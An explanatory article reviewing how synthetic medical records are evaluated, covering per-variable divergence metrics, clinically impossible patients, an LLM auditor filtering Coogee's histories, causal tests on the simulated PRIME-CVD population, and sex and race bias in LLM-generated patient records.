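Both versions have 50 men and ten pregnancies, so the JSD is 0 for each column. A simple rule finds the impossible patients. *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data* (2021) lists "Patient is male and pregnant" first among such rules and reports the share of all records that break one. Here that share is 5%, even though half of the pregnancies are impossible. If only one patient in 100 were pregnant, shuffling would make 0.5% of the records impossible, but still half of the pregnancies.

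Shuffling each variable separately makes the share of men among pregnant patients equal to their share of the dataset. *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models* shows the same effect in real records from a Washington health system, where 45% of patients were men. Its baseline drew every variable separately from those records. For three female-only diagnoses, 43% to 46% of the synthetic patients were men, and for three male-only diagnoses, 53% to 59% were women. This baseline matched the individual variables better than any of the five GANs tested.

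Checking only whether men have pregnancy diagnoses would not be enough. In one run of MedGAN, almost no men had the female-only diagnoses, but at least 99.6% of the patients with the male-only diagnoses were women.

More sophisticated generators can also have this problem. In *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026) trained six generators on a million German cancer cases. One of them, a probabilistic graphical model, had an average error for single variables that rounded to 0.0000. Yet about 4% of its pairs of values, such as a sex with a diagnosis, never occurred in the real data. Some of those pairs may be possible but rare. Another generator, PrivSyn, did equally well on single variables, and only 0.01% of its pairs were absent from the real data, so the fault is avoidable.

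Developers can also build rules into the generator, as in *ConSequence* (2023), whose synthetic patients broke none of the rules supplied. But someone has to write each rule, and much of medicine is too complicated for rules as simple as "men can't be pregnant." For example, a laboratory result from three days earlier may make an otherwise sensible drug dangerous for a particular patient.

### Coogee: synthetic histories with 32,000 kinds of event

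Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, used a language model to look for these subtler errors. Their generator, Coogee, is a small transformer that produces a patient's history one event at a time, including the gaps between events. Its 31,901-item vocabulary includes diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests. Each code is a single item, so Coogee can't join fragments of two codes into one that doesn't exist. It also uses PrimeKG, a database of known links between diseases, drugs and biological processes.

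The researchers trained Coogee on the records of 146,377 patients from MIMIC-IV. They then gave it the age, sex and other basic details of 18,071 patients who were not in the training data, and it generated a new history for each.

Coogee's synthetic histories matched the real ones closely on most statistical measures. The R² between real and synthetic frequencies, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.99 for single codes. It was 0.94 for pairs of codes, both within a visit and across consecutive visits. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, where 0 is a perfect match, was at most 0.06 for length of stay and for the gaps between events and between visits. The longest records were missing because Coogee can generate only 2,048 items per patient.

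Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Zhou and colleagues report an average difference in code frequency of 0.00. If the frequencies are shares of all codes, they add up to 1 in both datasets, so the average difference is zero for any generator. They also report that 95% of the differences were within about 0.0002. But with 31,901 codes, the average share is 0.00003, so a typical code could be several times too common and still fall within that range. R² also depends largely on the common codes.

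### What the clinicians found

Three clinicians read 20 real and 20 synthetic records without knowing which were which, and scored each from 1 to 10 for realism. They spent 5 to 30 hours on the task. According to the abstract, they found inconsistencies in 45% to 60% of the synthetic records.

Two of the clinicians mainly judged whether each record was coherent. They noticed that depression and nicotine dependence recurred implausibly often. On average, they scored synthetic records 1.3 and 1.5 points lower than real ones. These differences were not statistically significant, but a test with 20 records of each kind would miss a true difference of that size more than half the time.

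The third clinician checked whether records followed medical rules, for example whether laboratory values fit the diagnoses. The clinician scored all 20 real records as plausible but only 8 of the 20 synthetic ones. The share of synthetic records scored as implausible was therefore 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%.

Zhou and colleagues mention several kinds of error, including drugs prescribed without a plausible reason and men with pregnancy-related procedures, but don't report how often each occurs. The rates matter because a program can easily remove men's records that contain pregnancy-related procedures, while a clinician may need some time to recognize an unjustified prescription.

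A record that reviewers liked can still contain errors. The paper prints the full history of a synthetic woman in her late seventies who has heart bypass surgery. Reviewers gave it an average score of 7.7, partly because her haemoglobin falls after the operation and she is then diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss. But one blood test during surgery gives a pH of 7.89, far above the normal range of 7.35 to 7.45, while the carbon dioxide readings from the same moment imply a pH of about 7.5.

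The likely cause is how Coogee handles laboratory results. It chooses one of ten ranges, each containing a tenth of the real results, and a program then picks a number from that range, with every value equally likely. The top range extends to the highest results in the data, so extreme values come up too often. Comparing how often each test or range occurs would not reveal this.

The same woman has a code for angina and another for heart disease "without angina pectoris". This contradiction may come from the real data. The researchers converted older diagnoses from ICD-9, which coded the two conditions separately, so the conversion could have given real patients the same pair of codes. A generator can therefore reproduce its training data accurately and still produce clinically inconsistent records.

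### What filtering changed

Zhou and colleagues then used Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to audit the records. They prompted it to act as a chief medical officer and check whether the diagnoses, drugs and test results made sense together, whether they fitted the patient's age and sex, and whether the timing was realistic. The model scored each record from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 7.

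The clinicians and three larger language models then took part in a second blinded round, which used synthetic records that had passed the filter. The effect size in the table is the standardized mean difference between the scores for real and synthetic records.

| Reviewer | Real, before and after | Synthetic, before and after | Effect size, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 (story) | 7.45 → 6.45 | 6.15 → 6.00 | 0.59 → 0.18 |
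| Clinician 2 (story) | 6.30 → 5.50 | 4.80 → 4.05 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| Clinician 3 (rules) | 8.10 → 6.90 | 5.60 → 5.80 | 1.60 → 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 6.25 → 6.10 | 4.80 → 5.15 | 1.13 → 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.25 → 8.05 | 4.85 → 5.75 | 1.50 → 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.50 → 7.15 | 5.30 → 6.70 | 1.11 → 0.20 |

The gap between scores for real and synthetic records narrowed for five of the six reviewers, which Zhou and colleagues credit to the filter. But for the clinicians, most of the change came from lower scores for the real records, which were not filtered. Clinician 3's gap shrank by 1.4 points, of which 1.2 came from lower scores for the real records and 0.2 from higher scores for the synthetic ones. The other two clinicians scored the filtered records slightly lower than the unfiltered ones. The clinicians may have become stricter, or the real records in the second round may have been more unusual.

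The synthetic records did improve in the language models' assessments. The improvement was largest with Qwen3-Max, which belongs to the same family as the auditor and may share its preferences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point to the improvement with GPT-5, which was a quarter as large.

Clinician 3 judged 13 of the 20 filtered records plausible, compared with 8 of 20 before filtering. This is the best human evidence for the filter, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Seven of the filtered records still failed, so about a third of the filtered dataset might not make clinical sense.

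The abstract also states that prediction models trained on the audited records "matched or even exceeded" those trained on real ones. In tests on real patients, this was true of the AUC for only one of the four tasks, readmission (0.62, compared with 0.61 for models trained on real records). The AUC was lower for deaths in hospital (0.69 compared with 0.76), length of stay (0.74 compared with 0.77) and identifying 25 groups of conditions (0.91 compared with 0.96). Zhou and colleagues don't compare filtered with unfiltered records on these tasks, so the results don't show whether the audit helped.

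The model that predicts deaths caught 98% of them, compared with 75% for the model trained on real data, and the paper presents this as a strength. But if the published F1 scores refer to deaths, only about 54% of the patients it flagged died, compared with 69% for the other model. It probably caught more deaths by flagging many more patients.

### How far to trust an automated auditor

The evidence that language models can replace clinicians here is thin. Zhou and colleagues measured the three larger models' agreement with Clinician 3 using an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and got 0.34, 0.56 and 0.61. They call this high, but common guidelines class values below 0.5 as poor and those from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate. Some of the agreement may also come from all the raters giving synthetic records lower scores, without noticing the same errors. The study reports no such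 figure for Qwen3-30B, the model used for filtering.

In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical language models, a clinician checked 60 items of training material and found factual errors in six. Two language models reviewed the same items, and each found three of those six. The models caught nine and eight of the ten items the clinician rejected, but they would also have removed 17 and 11 of the 50 the clinician accepted, so most of the items removed would have been acceptable.

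*CareTransition-Audit* (2026) tested language models on hospital discharge summaries. Every model's agreement with clinician-validated labels was below 0.6 on Cohen's kappa. The models often answered a firm yes or no where the clinician had marked the record unclear.

Removing good records is a serious problem because the ones an auditor rejects are unlikely to be a random sample. Real patients sometimes have strange combinations of diseases, receive questionable drugs or have badly kept records. GPT-5 gave the real MIMIC records an average score of only about 6.2, so a cut-off of 7 would have discarded many of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poorer predictions for length of stay to the auditor removing extreme cases. They don't report how many records the filter removed or how it scored real ones.

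An automated auditor is still useful for finding suspicious records for a person to read, and it can check far more records than three clinicians could. Before using one as a filter, a team should run it on real records to see how many it rejects, then repeat the statistical comparison on the synthetic records that remain. Fixed rules are better for errors such as men recorded as pregnant, because they give the same answer every time.

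### PRIME-CVD: a population whose causes are known

Clinicians reading individual records can spot an impossible patient but can't tell whether smoking raises the risk of heart disease by the right amount across the dataset. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) studied this problem with PRIME-CVD, a simulated population of 50,000 Australian adults. Kuo, Tania and colleagues (2026) built this population for teaching, using published statistics and no patient records, and described it in *PRIME-CVD*.

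Each simulated person has ten characteristics: age, neighbourhood disadvantage, smoking, body mass index, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), blood pressure, kidney function and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar). The simulator connects them with 19 causal links, such as one from age to blood pressure. About 4% of the people have a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event within five years.

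Kuo and colleagues trained four generators on this population: a GAN (WGAN-GP), a hybrid of WGAN-GP and a variational autoencoder, a diffusion model, and a masked model. The masked model starts from an original record, hides a quarter of the values and predicts them from the rest, and does this three times. On average, 42% of the values (0.75³) are never hidden and remain exact copies, which gives this generator an advantage in any test of resemblance.

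The researchers matched their tests to the three kinds of question epidemiologists ask: descriptive (how common something is in a group), predictive (who will fall ill) and causal (what leads to what).

### Descriptive test: did the individual variables match?

The paper concludes from plots that all four generators reproduced the distributions of individual variables, though those from the diffusion and masked models were visibly too narrow for some measurements. Its appendix contradicts this for at least one generator. When the population was divided into fifths by disadvantage, the diffusion model's median age was 10 to 12 years too high in every fifth. The median for everyone must lie between the lowest and highest of the five medians, so it was also at least ten years too high. That implies a JSD for age of at least 0.049 bits, about three times the value in the three-group example that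 introduced the measure. Calculating the JSD would therefore have revealed an error that the researchers missed when they inspected the plots.

Median blood pressure in WGAN-GP's records was 12 to 21 mmHg too low within the same groups. The paper describes the errors in disease rates as small, at one to four percentage points, but some of the diseases are rare. In the original data, 0.44% of the least disadvantaged fifth had chronic kidney disease. The diffusion model added about four percentage points, making the disease roughly ten times as common.

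Some individual variables in the study did not match, so it is weaker evidence than its abstract suggests for the claim that matching them isn't enough. The masked model came closest, with median ages within about two years of the real ones.

### Predictive test: hazard ratios and calibration

For predictions, Kuo and colleagues fitted a Cox model, a standard way to relate patients' characteristics to when an event happens. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among people who have not yet had one. For a person with characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on, the model is

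hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp( β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … )

The hazard ratio for a characteristic, exp(β), is the factor that multiplies the hazard when that characteristic rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In the original data, the ratio for age is 1.07 per year, so ten more years roughly double the hazard (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97).

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. The researchers applied each model to the original population, sorted people into 20 groups by predicted risk, and compared the average prediction in each group with the share who had an event. They then fitted a line through zero:

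observed rate ≈ slope × predicted risk

calibration error = |slope − 1|

A slope of 0.8 means that events occurred about 80% as often as predicted. Slopes of 0.8 and 1.2 both give an error of 0.2, so the error doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low.

| Training data | Hazard ratio, ex-smokers | Hazard ratio, HbA1c | Calibration error within disadvantage groups |
|---|---|---|---|
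| Original population | 1.44 | 2.00 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.80 | 1.90 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.58 to 0.99 |
| Diffusion model | 23.68 | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.80 |
| Masked model | 1.31 | 2.08 | 0.04 to 0.45 |

A researcher with only WGAN-GP's records would conclude that former smokers have a lower risk than people who never smoked. The 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.96 would make the finding look solid, because the interval reflects the number of records but not the generator's errors. In the diffusion model's records, higher blood sugar would seem to protect the heart.

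These comparisons are fair only when the models are fitted in the same way. The paper that introduced PRIME-CVD reports a hazard ratio of 1.17 for ex-smokers, while the later study reports 1.44 for the same population.

The model trained on WGAN-GP's synthetic data had the lowest calibration error for the whole population, at 0.048, compared with 0.065 for the model trained on the original data. But within every disadvantage group, its error was at least 0.15. Chance is unlikely to explain these larger errors, because each group had more than 300 events, enough to measure its event rate to within about 5% (one standard error).

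An overall error of 0.048 is possible only if the model overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. Compared with the least disadvantaged group, the next two groups had hazard ratios of 0.54 and 0.63 in WGAN-GP's records, but 1.03 and 1.17 in the original data. The model therefore probably overestimated risk in the least disadvantaged group, where the error was 0.35. A slope of 0.65 in that group would mean predicting a risk of about 5% for people whose true risk is 3.4%. A health service that used the model to decide who should be offered preventive drugs would offer them to too many of its least disadvantaged patients.

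### Causal test: graph distance

For the causal test, the researchers used Greedy Equivalence Search, an algorithm that looks for a network of links that explains the data. It begins with no links, adds those that most improve a score, and then removes any that no longer help. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

−2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × ln(number of records)

A better fit lowers the score, and each extra link raises it. The researchers ran the algorithm on the original and synthetic data and counted the pairs of variables on which the two networks disagreed. A pair counts as one error if only one network links the two variables, or if the links point in opposite directions. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so this graph distance runs from 0 to 45.

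Over 20 runs, the median distance was 16 for the masked model, 18 for WGAN-GP, 26 for the hybrid and 32 for the diffusion model. Most errors were links that the original network doesn't have.

Kuo and colleagues do not compare the generators with a simple baseline, the original data with every column shuffled separately. The original network seems to have 12 links, because the reported shares of its links that each generator recovered are nearly all twelfths, such as 0.58, 0.83 and 0.92. The algorithm would find almost no links in the shuffled data, so the distance would be about 12. That is better than the median for any of the four generators, although the shuffled data would contain no relations between variables.

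The distance is also very sensitive to weak relations. With 50,000 records, the algorithm adds a link for any remaining correlation above about 0.015, which is far too small to matter to a clinician. Inventing a link that weak raises the distance as much as losing the link between diabetes and blood sugar. The share of links recovered is therefore worth reporting alongside the distance. The masked model recovered the largest share, with a median of 92%, and the hybrid recovered the smallest, with a median of 58%.

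The test's reference was the network that the algorithm found in the original data, not the known causes that were the main reason to choose PRIME-CVD. That network has about 12 links, while the simulator has 19, partly because the researchers kept only links whose direction they could determine from the data. The test is useful for checking whether an analyst would reach the same network from both datasets, but it doesn't show whether either network is right.

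### How far the PRIME-CVD results apply

Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset. It is also simulated, with ten tidy variables and mostly simple relations between them. Real records have more variables and many missing values, which could make the task harder, but a generator's failures on this dataset don't show how large its errors would be on hospital data.

The results are also weak evidence about which type of generator is best. The diffusion model was small, with 32 units in each hidden layer, and the paper describes no search for better settings. When Escudié and colleagues tuned six generators separately for each of four datasets, the diffusion model TabDDPM came second on all four. On the German cancer data, only 0.03% of TabDDPM's pairs of values were invented.

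There is some evidence from real patients that synthetic records can support good predictions even when they contain implausible histories. *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* describes five synthetic versions of a real population. Prediction models performed about as well on the synthetic data as on the real data, but in some versions, diagnoses developed over time in biologically implausible ways when the researchers analyzed men and women separately.

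## Bias: sex and race in patient records generated by language models

Some errors appear only when researchers look at men and women separately, and such errors are one form of bias. In work on synthetic records, "bias" has three meanings:

- A group of patients is missing or too common. Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two GPT models for 250 British patients each and got no very young or old people. A divergence calculated on age, sex or race can detect this.
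- A group is present in the right numbers, but its records are less accurate than other people's. A divergence can detect this only if researchers calculate it separately for each group.
- The real records already reflect unequal care, for example because doctors test some patients less often. No comparison with those same records can detect this.

### Seven open models and 140,000 records

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, researchers had seven open language models write patient records for 20 diseases. The models were three sizes of Qwen (1.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters), two of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion) and two of Yi (6 and 34 billion). The researchers inserted each disease into ten standard prompts and ran every prompt 100 times, so each model wrote 1,000 records per disease, or 20,000 in all. They extracted each patient's sex and race with software and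 checked the results by hand.

They first measured completeness:

completeness score = records that state every required attribute / all records

The only required attributes were sex and race, so a high score doesn't mean a record is medically detailed. The smallest Qwen model scored 63.4% and the larger Yi model 96.8%.

Their measure of bias was the statistical parity difference (SPD):

SPD = group's share of the generated patients − group's share of real patients with the disease

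The researchers called a group over-represented if its SPD was above +10 percentage points and under-represented if it was below −10.

The real shares came from American statistics. For example, men make up 52.2% of people with high blood pressure, and women make up 89.3% of people with lupus. Some sources count reported cases, as for tuberculosis, and others count deaths, as for infective endocarditis. A gap of a few points could therefore come from the reference figures, but many of the gaps were far larger.

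### Almost every patient with high blood pressure was a man

The SPD counts a record with no stated sex as belonging to neither group, which can make a model look biased when it has only left the sex out of some records. In the smallest Qwen model's lupus records, 77.2% of patients were listed as women, and the study classes women as under-represented. But 15.3% of the records gave no sex, and women made up 91% of the rest, close to the real share.

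The table below therefore leaves out records with no stated sex. The last column shows the average absolute error in the share of men across the 17 diseases for which the study gives figures by sex.

| Source of patients | Men, rheumatoid arthritis | Men, depression | Men, high blood pressure | Men, HIV | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real American patients | 26% | 37% | 52% | 81% | |
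| Qwen, 1.8 billion | 19% | 26% | 51% | 58% | 13 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 1% | 11% | 95% | 100% | 29 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100% | 33 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 12% | 50% | 85% | 89% | 26 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0% | 9% | 96% | 100% | 32 |
| Yi, 6 billion | 25% | 35% | 95% | 95% | 21 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 1% | 54% | 95% | 96% | 28 |

In all three families, the larger models made larger errors. The study's abstract describes this as a trade-off between performance and bias, although the text reports that the trend for sex was not statistically significant. The researchers also note that the smaller Yi and Qwen models showed fewer biases mainly because they produced so many invalid records. The pattern remains when records with no stated sex are removed, but seven models from three families are too few to establish a general relationship between model size and error.

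A likely reason for the errors is that a model asked for one patient describes a typical one. Slightly more than half of Americans with high blood pressure are men, so a man is the best single guess. A model that makes that guess 1,000 times produces records that are plausible individually but implausible as a collection, because all of them describe men.

This can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes get the majority wrong. Most of the patients with depression generated by the larger Yi model were men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compared Chinese models with Chinese national statistics and found that 79.2% of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure were men, while the real share was 42.4%.

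The JSD can detect these errors if researchers calculate it separately for each disease. For high blood pressure in the largest Qwen model's records, it is about 0.25 bits. Pooling the 17 diseases hides most of the problem, because the missing women with high blood pressure partly cancel out the missing men with depression. Men make up 69% of the pooled synthetic patients, compared with 49% at the real rates, which gives a JSD of only 0.03 bits.

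### Race: consistent for Hispanic patients, erratic for Black patients

All seven models produced too few Hispanic patients, with average SPDs between −9.5 and −13.3 points. Missing data cannot explain this, because the larger Yi model included a race in nearly every record and still had an SPD of −13.0 for Hispanic patients.

The generated records had too few Black patients in some cases and too many in others. Black people make up 14.7% of Americans with high blood pressure, but they made up 1.1% of such patients in the smaller Yi model's records and 77.2% in the larger model's.

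Averages hide these errors because positive and negative values cancel out. Across all models and diseases, the SPD for Black patients averaged only +1.1 points. For the largest Qwen model it averaged +2.7, but that average includes +59.4 for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and −30.4 for hepatitis B. The model's average absolute error was 17 points.

The 10-point limit also cannot detect the omission of small groups. Black people make up 6.5% of Americans with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. The smaller Yi model produced no Black patients with it, yet the SPD of −6.5 stays within the limit. As with rare diagnoses, the omission has little effect on the JSD, which is about 0.03 bits. Dividing the synthetic share by the real share would give zero and make the omission obvious.

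### Reasoning models did no better

The seven models are old, but Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, found similar errors in cases written by GPT-4. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two models that work through a problem before answering. The researchers generated 36,000 short cases covering 18 conditions, specified American patients and counted a gap of more than 20 percentage points as significant.

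| Result | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in the share of Black patients (points) | +15 | +44 | +31 |
| Conditions with a significant error for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a significant error for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the change. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The reasoning often included a claim that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, and the model then generated a patient from that group without using any actual rates. Extra reasoning may strengthen a stereotype in this way. Both models date from early 2025, and the results don't show how current models behave.

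Developers can avoid this error by having a program draw each patient's sex and race from published rates before the model writes the record. Lai and colleagues' Patient-Zero does this for several traits. This method corrects the number of patients in each group, but it doesn't ensure that the records describe them accurately.

### The right number of patients with the wrong records

*Almost Clinical* (2026) tested for racial bias by changing only the patient's ethnicity in otherwise identical mental health stories. Llama's records mentioned cocaine 259 times for White British patients and 1,857 times for Afro-Caribbean patients. You could not find this difference by counting the patients in each group, because the researchers had set those numbers.

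*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) compared depression scores simulated by four inexpensive language models with those from a national American health survey. The models answered psychological questionnaires as 120 kinds of people, 28,800 times in all. On a depression scale from 0 to 24, they exaggerated depression in every group that the survey covers, but by different amounts. Low-income people averaged 4.3 in the survey and 9.7 in the simulation, while high-income people averaged 2.2 and 5.0, so the gap between the two groups more than doubled.

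Part of that increase comes from the wording of the prompts, which gave the low-income people Medicaid, the public insurance for poor Americans. When the comparison is limited to real people who are both poor and on Medicaid, the error falls from 5.5 points to 4.2, still well above the 2.8 points for high-income people.

The simulation also failed to reproduce a real difference between racial groups. Black Americans averaged 0.3 points higher than White Americans in the survey but 0.1 points lower in the simulation. Two of the four models shrank the gap, and the others flattened or reversed it.

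A clinician reading the cases one by one would probably have noticed little. Of the high-scoring cases, 97.3% had symptoms that met a formal rule for diagnosing depression.

### How errors in two groups cancel out

Suppose a dataset has two groups of equal size, A and B. The synthetic data give each group the other's rate of diabetes.

| Patients | Real diabetes rate | Synthetic diabetes rate | JSD (bits) |
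|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 10% | 0.014 |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Everyone | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The JSD is 0 for both group membership and diabetes, because the group sizes and the overall diabetes rate in the synthetic data match those in the real data. Yet patients in group A are twice as likely as those in group B to have diabetes in the real data and half as likely in the synthetic data.

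For group A, the average of the real and synthetic distributions is 15% with diabetes and 85% without. The KL divergences of the real and synthetic distributions from this average are about 0.0130 and 0.0157 bits, and the mean of the two is the JSD, 0.014 bits. Group B has the same JSD because its real and synthetic rates are those of group A swapped. A JSD calculated on all four combinations of group and diabetes is also 0.014 bits, because it equals the average of the two groups' values when the group sizes match.

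A complete reversal of who is at risk produces a JSD that would count as excellent in many papers. Publishing the rates is more useful, since anyone can see that 20% has become 10%.

Small groups are also hard to check. If each dataset had only 100 patients from group A, chance alone would produce a JSD of 0.014 bits or more about once in twenty comparisons. Chance produces larger JSDs in smaller groups, so a higher JSD for a minority doesn't by itself prove that the generator represents that group less accurately.

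*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking quality separately for each group, because an overall score can hide failures in minority groups. For example, Kuo and colleagues found calibration errors within disadvantage groups but not in the whole population.

Checking sex and race separately can miss bias that appears only when attributes are combined. In 2021, *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* compared each group's share of the synthetic and real data. In one dataset, based on the American Time Use Survey, sex and age each looked fair, but women aged 75 and over were under-represented.

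### Adding variables to synthetic intensive-care records

Records with more variables can misrepresent a group in more ways. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) tested commercial models against eICU, a database of intensive-care stays at many American hospitals. They gave OpenAI's o1 a small sample of real rows and asked it for more. They then used the synthetic patients to train a model that predicts death in intensive care, and tested it on real patients.

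The results below are for 1,000 synthetic patients. Lin and colleagues measured resemblance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which they calculated for each variable separately and then averaged.

| Number of variables | Average KL divergence | AUC on real patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.169 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.81 |
| 15 | Not reported | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.247 | 0.53 |
| 83 | 0.296 | 0.51 |

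With 20 variables, the prediction model did little better than guessing. Lin and colleagues had added the variables in order of importance, so the data still included the first ten. The most likely explanation is that o1 could no longer keep the relations between variables realistic, which a divergence calculated separately for each variable cannot measure. Gemini and Claude also did best with ten variables.

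With ten variables, raising the number of patients from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the AUC from 0.81 to 0.92. The paper's tables don't include results for a model trained on 1,000 real patients with all 83 variables, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the small sample.

The KL divergence was a poor guide to which prompt worked best. A prompt that stressed the data's format and rules had a divergence of 0.52 and an AUC of 0.62, while one that asked for equal numbers of patients from each sex and race had a divergence of 0.30 and an AUC of 0.51.

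Lin and colleagues also calculated the average divergence by demographic group. With the equal-numbers prompt, it was 0.33 for Black and Asian patients, 0.36 for Hispanic patients, 0.40 for patients of other races and 0.39 for women. They concluded that the disparity between racial groups was minimal. But the table has no rows for White patients or men, so it can't show whether the records of minorities or women are worse than theirs.

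Counting the women in a synthetic dataset isn't enough, because it can include almost exactly the right share of women and still give them unrealistic test results. In a dataset with all 83 variables, the divergence was 0.003 for the sex column, one of the best results for any variable, but above 0.8 for bilirubin, a blood test of liver function.

### Disparate impact: a test on census data

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, proposed a formal definition of unequal accuracy. For each group, they take the loss from using synthetic data:

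loss for a group = performance with real training data − performance with synthetic training data

Both models are tested on real members of the group. A generator has no disparate impact if the losses in performance for any two groups differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Researchers can use a distance between real and synthetic records instead of this loss. The definition assumes that the real data are sound, so it can't detect bias already in them.

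Their main test was to predict income level from census data, not clinical records. The data covered nearly 490,000 people in five American states, with about ten times as many White people as Black people. The generators were statistical models of the relations between variables, not language models.

The table shows two of them, MST and AIM, without privacy noise. MST allows only a simple tree of relations, while AIM allows richer ones. The distance is the total variation distance, averaged over pairs of variables and multiplied by 100. The loss is the fall in AUC, also multiplied by 100.

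| Generator | Measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | Distance | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, one model for everyone | Loss of AUC | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| AIM, a model for each group | Distance | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| AIM, a model for each group | Loss of AUC | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| MST, one model for everyone | Distance | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
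| MST, one model for everyone | Loss of AUC | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| MST, a model for each group | Distance | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| MST, a model for each group | Loss of AUC | 7.3 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 11.4 |

Every generator in the study reproduced Black people's records less accurately than White people's. Chance explains a little of the gap, because distances are larger in smaller samples. But chance can hardly explain much of the 11 or 12 in the first row, because the distances for Black people fall to about 3 when AIM trains a separate model for each group.

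Andrey and colleagues used artificial data to separate the causes of bias. The generator has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small. If it is too simple, it is less accurate for groups whose variables have more complicated relations. Privacy noise also distorts data on small groups more, since an error of ten people changes a count of 1,000 by 1% and a count of 100 by 10%. These causes can add up. A generator that learns one set of relations for everyone may learn the set that fits the majority.

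A smaller distance did not always make the data more useful. With a separate MST model for each group, the distance for Black men fell from 16.0 to 6.9, but their loss of AUC rose from 8.0 to 16.2. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate models missed relationships that mattered for predicting income. Measuring divergence group by group is a good way to find problems, but a team that plans to train a prediction model also needs to test the model's performance in each group.

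Fairness checks on synthetic records are still uncommon in medicine. *CLEO closed loop framework for synthesizing medical privacy preserving tabular data*, published in July 2026, reports a fidelity score of 0.92 out of 1, with 30% of the weight on one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Its authors state that they did not assess fairness. The data describe 1,035 patients with brain aneurysms, most of which had ruptured. One prediction model trained on the synthetic records was right for 84.5% of real test patients, but calling every aneurysm ruptured would have been right for 83.7%. Despite the high fidelity score, the model nearly ignored patients with unruptured aneurysms.

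*Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a November 2026 review, likewise found that only some studies of model-written teaching cases explicitly evaluated bias.

### When the real records are biased

All these comparisons treat the real data as correct. *Rethinking Trust in Synthetic Health Data*, which draws on seven European research projects, notes that quality measures often assume the source data are unbiased and representative, and that this is rarely true in health care. *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare* adds that a model trained on records of discriminatory care learns the discrimination as if it were medical knowledge.

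Suppose that, in the earlier diabetes example, 20% of people in both groups have diabetes, but doctors test group B so rarely that only half of its cases are recorded. The real records then show rates of 20% and 10%. A generator that reproduces these rates exactly has a JSD of 0 in both groups, but it also reproduces the missed diagnoses. A generator that gives both groups the true rate of 20% has a JSD of 0.014 bits in group B. The generator that swapped the groups' rates had the same score, although here the difference from the real records corrects for the missed diagnoses.

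Some researchers deliberately make synthetic data that differ from the source. Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*, used a generative model to make up for the under-representation of some ethnic groups and sexes in health data. FairPlay, the system described in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, adds synthetic patients to the real training data until groups and outcomes are balanced.

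A balanced dataset has to differ from its source. If a group makes up 10% of the real patients and 50% of the balanced ones, the JSD for group membership is about 0.15 bits, however good the records are. It makes more sense to compare the group sizes with the balance the developers intended. The records within each group can still be usefully compared with the source, because adding patients to a group shouldn't change what its members are like.

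Balancing doesn't correct missed diagnoses, however. If the new patients in group B have diabetes at the recorded rate of 10%, the dataset contains more people from group B but the rate is still wrong. Finding that error requires evidence from outside the hospital's records, such as a survey that tests everyone's blood sugar whether or not a doctor has ordered a test.
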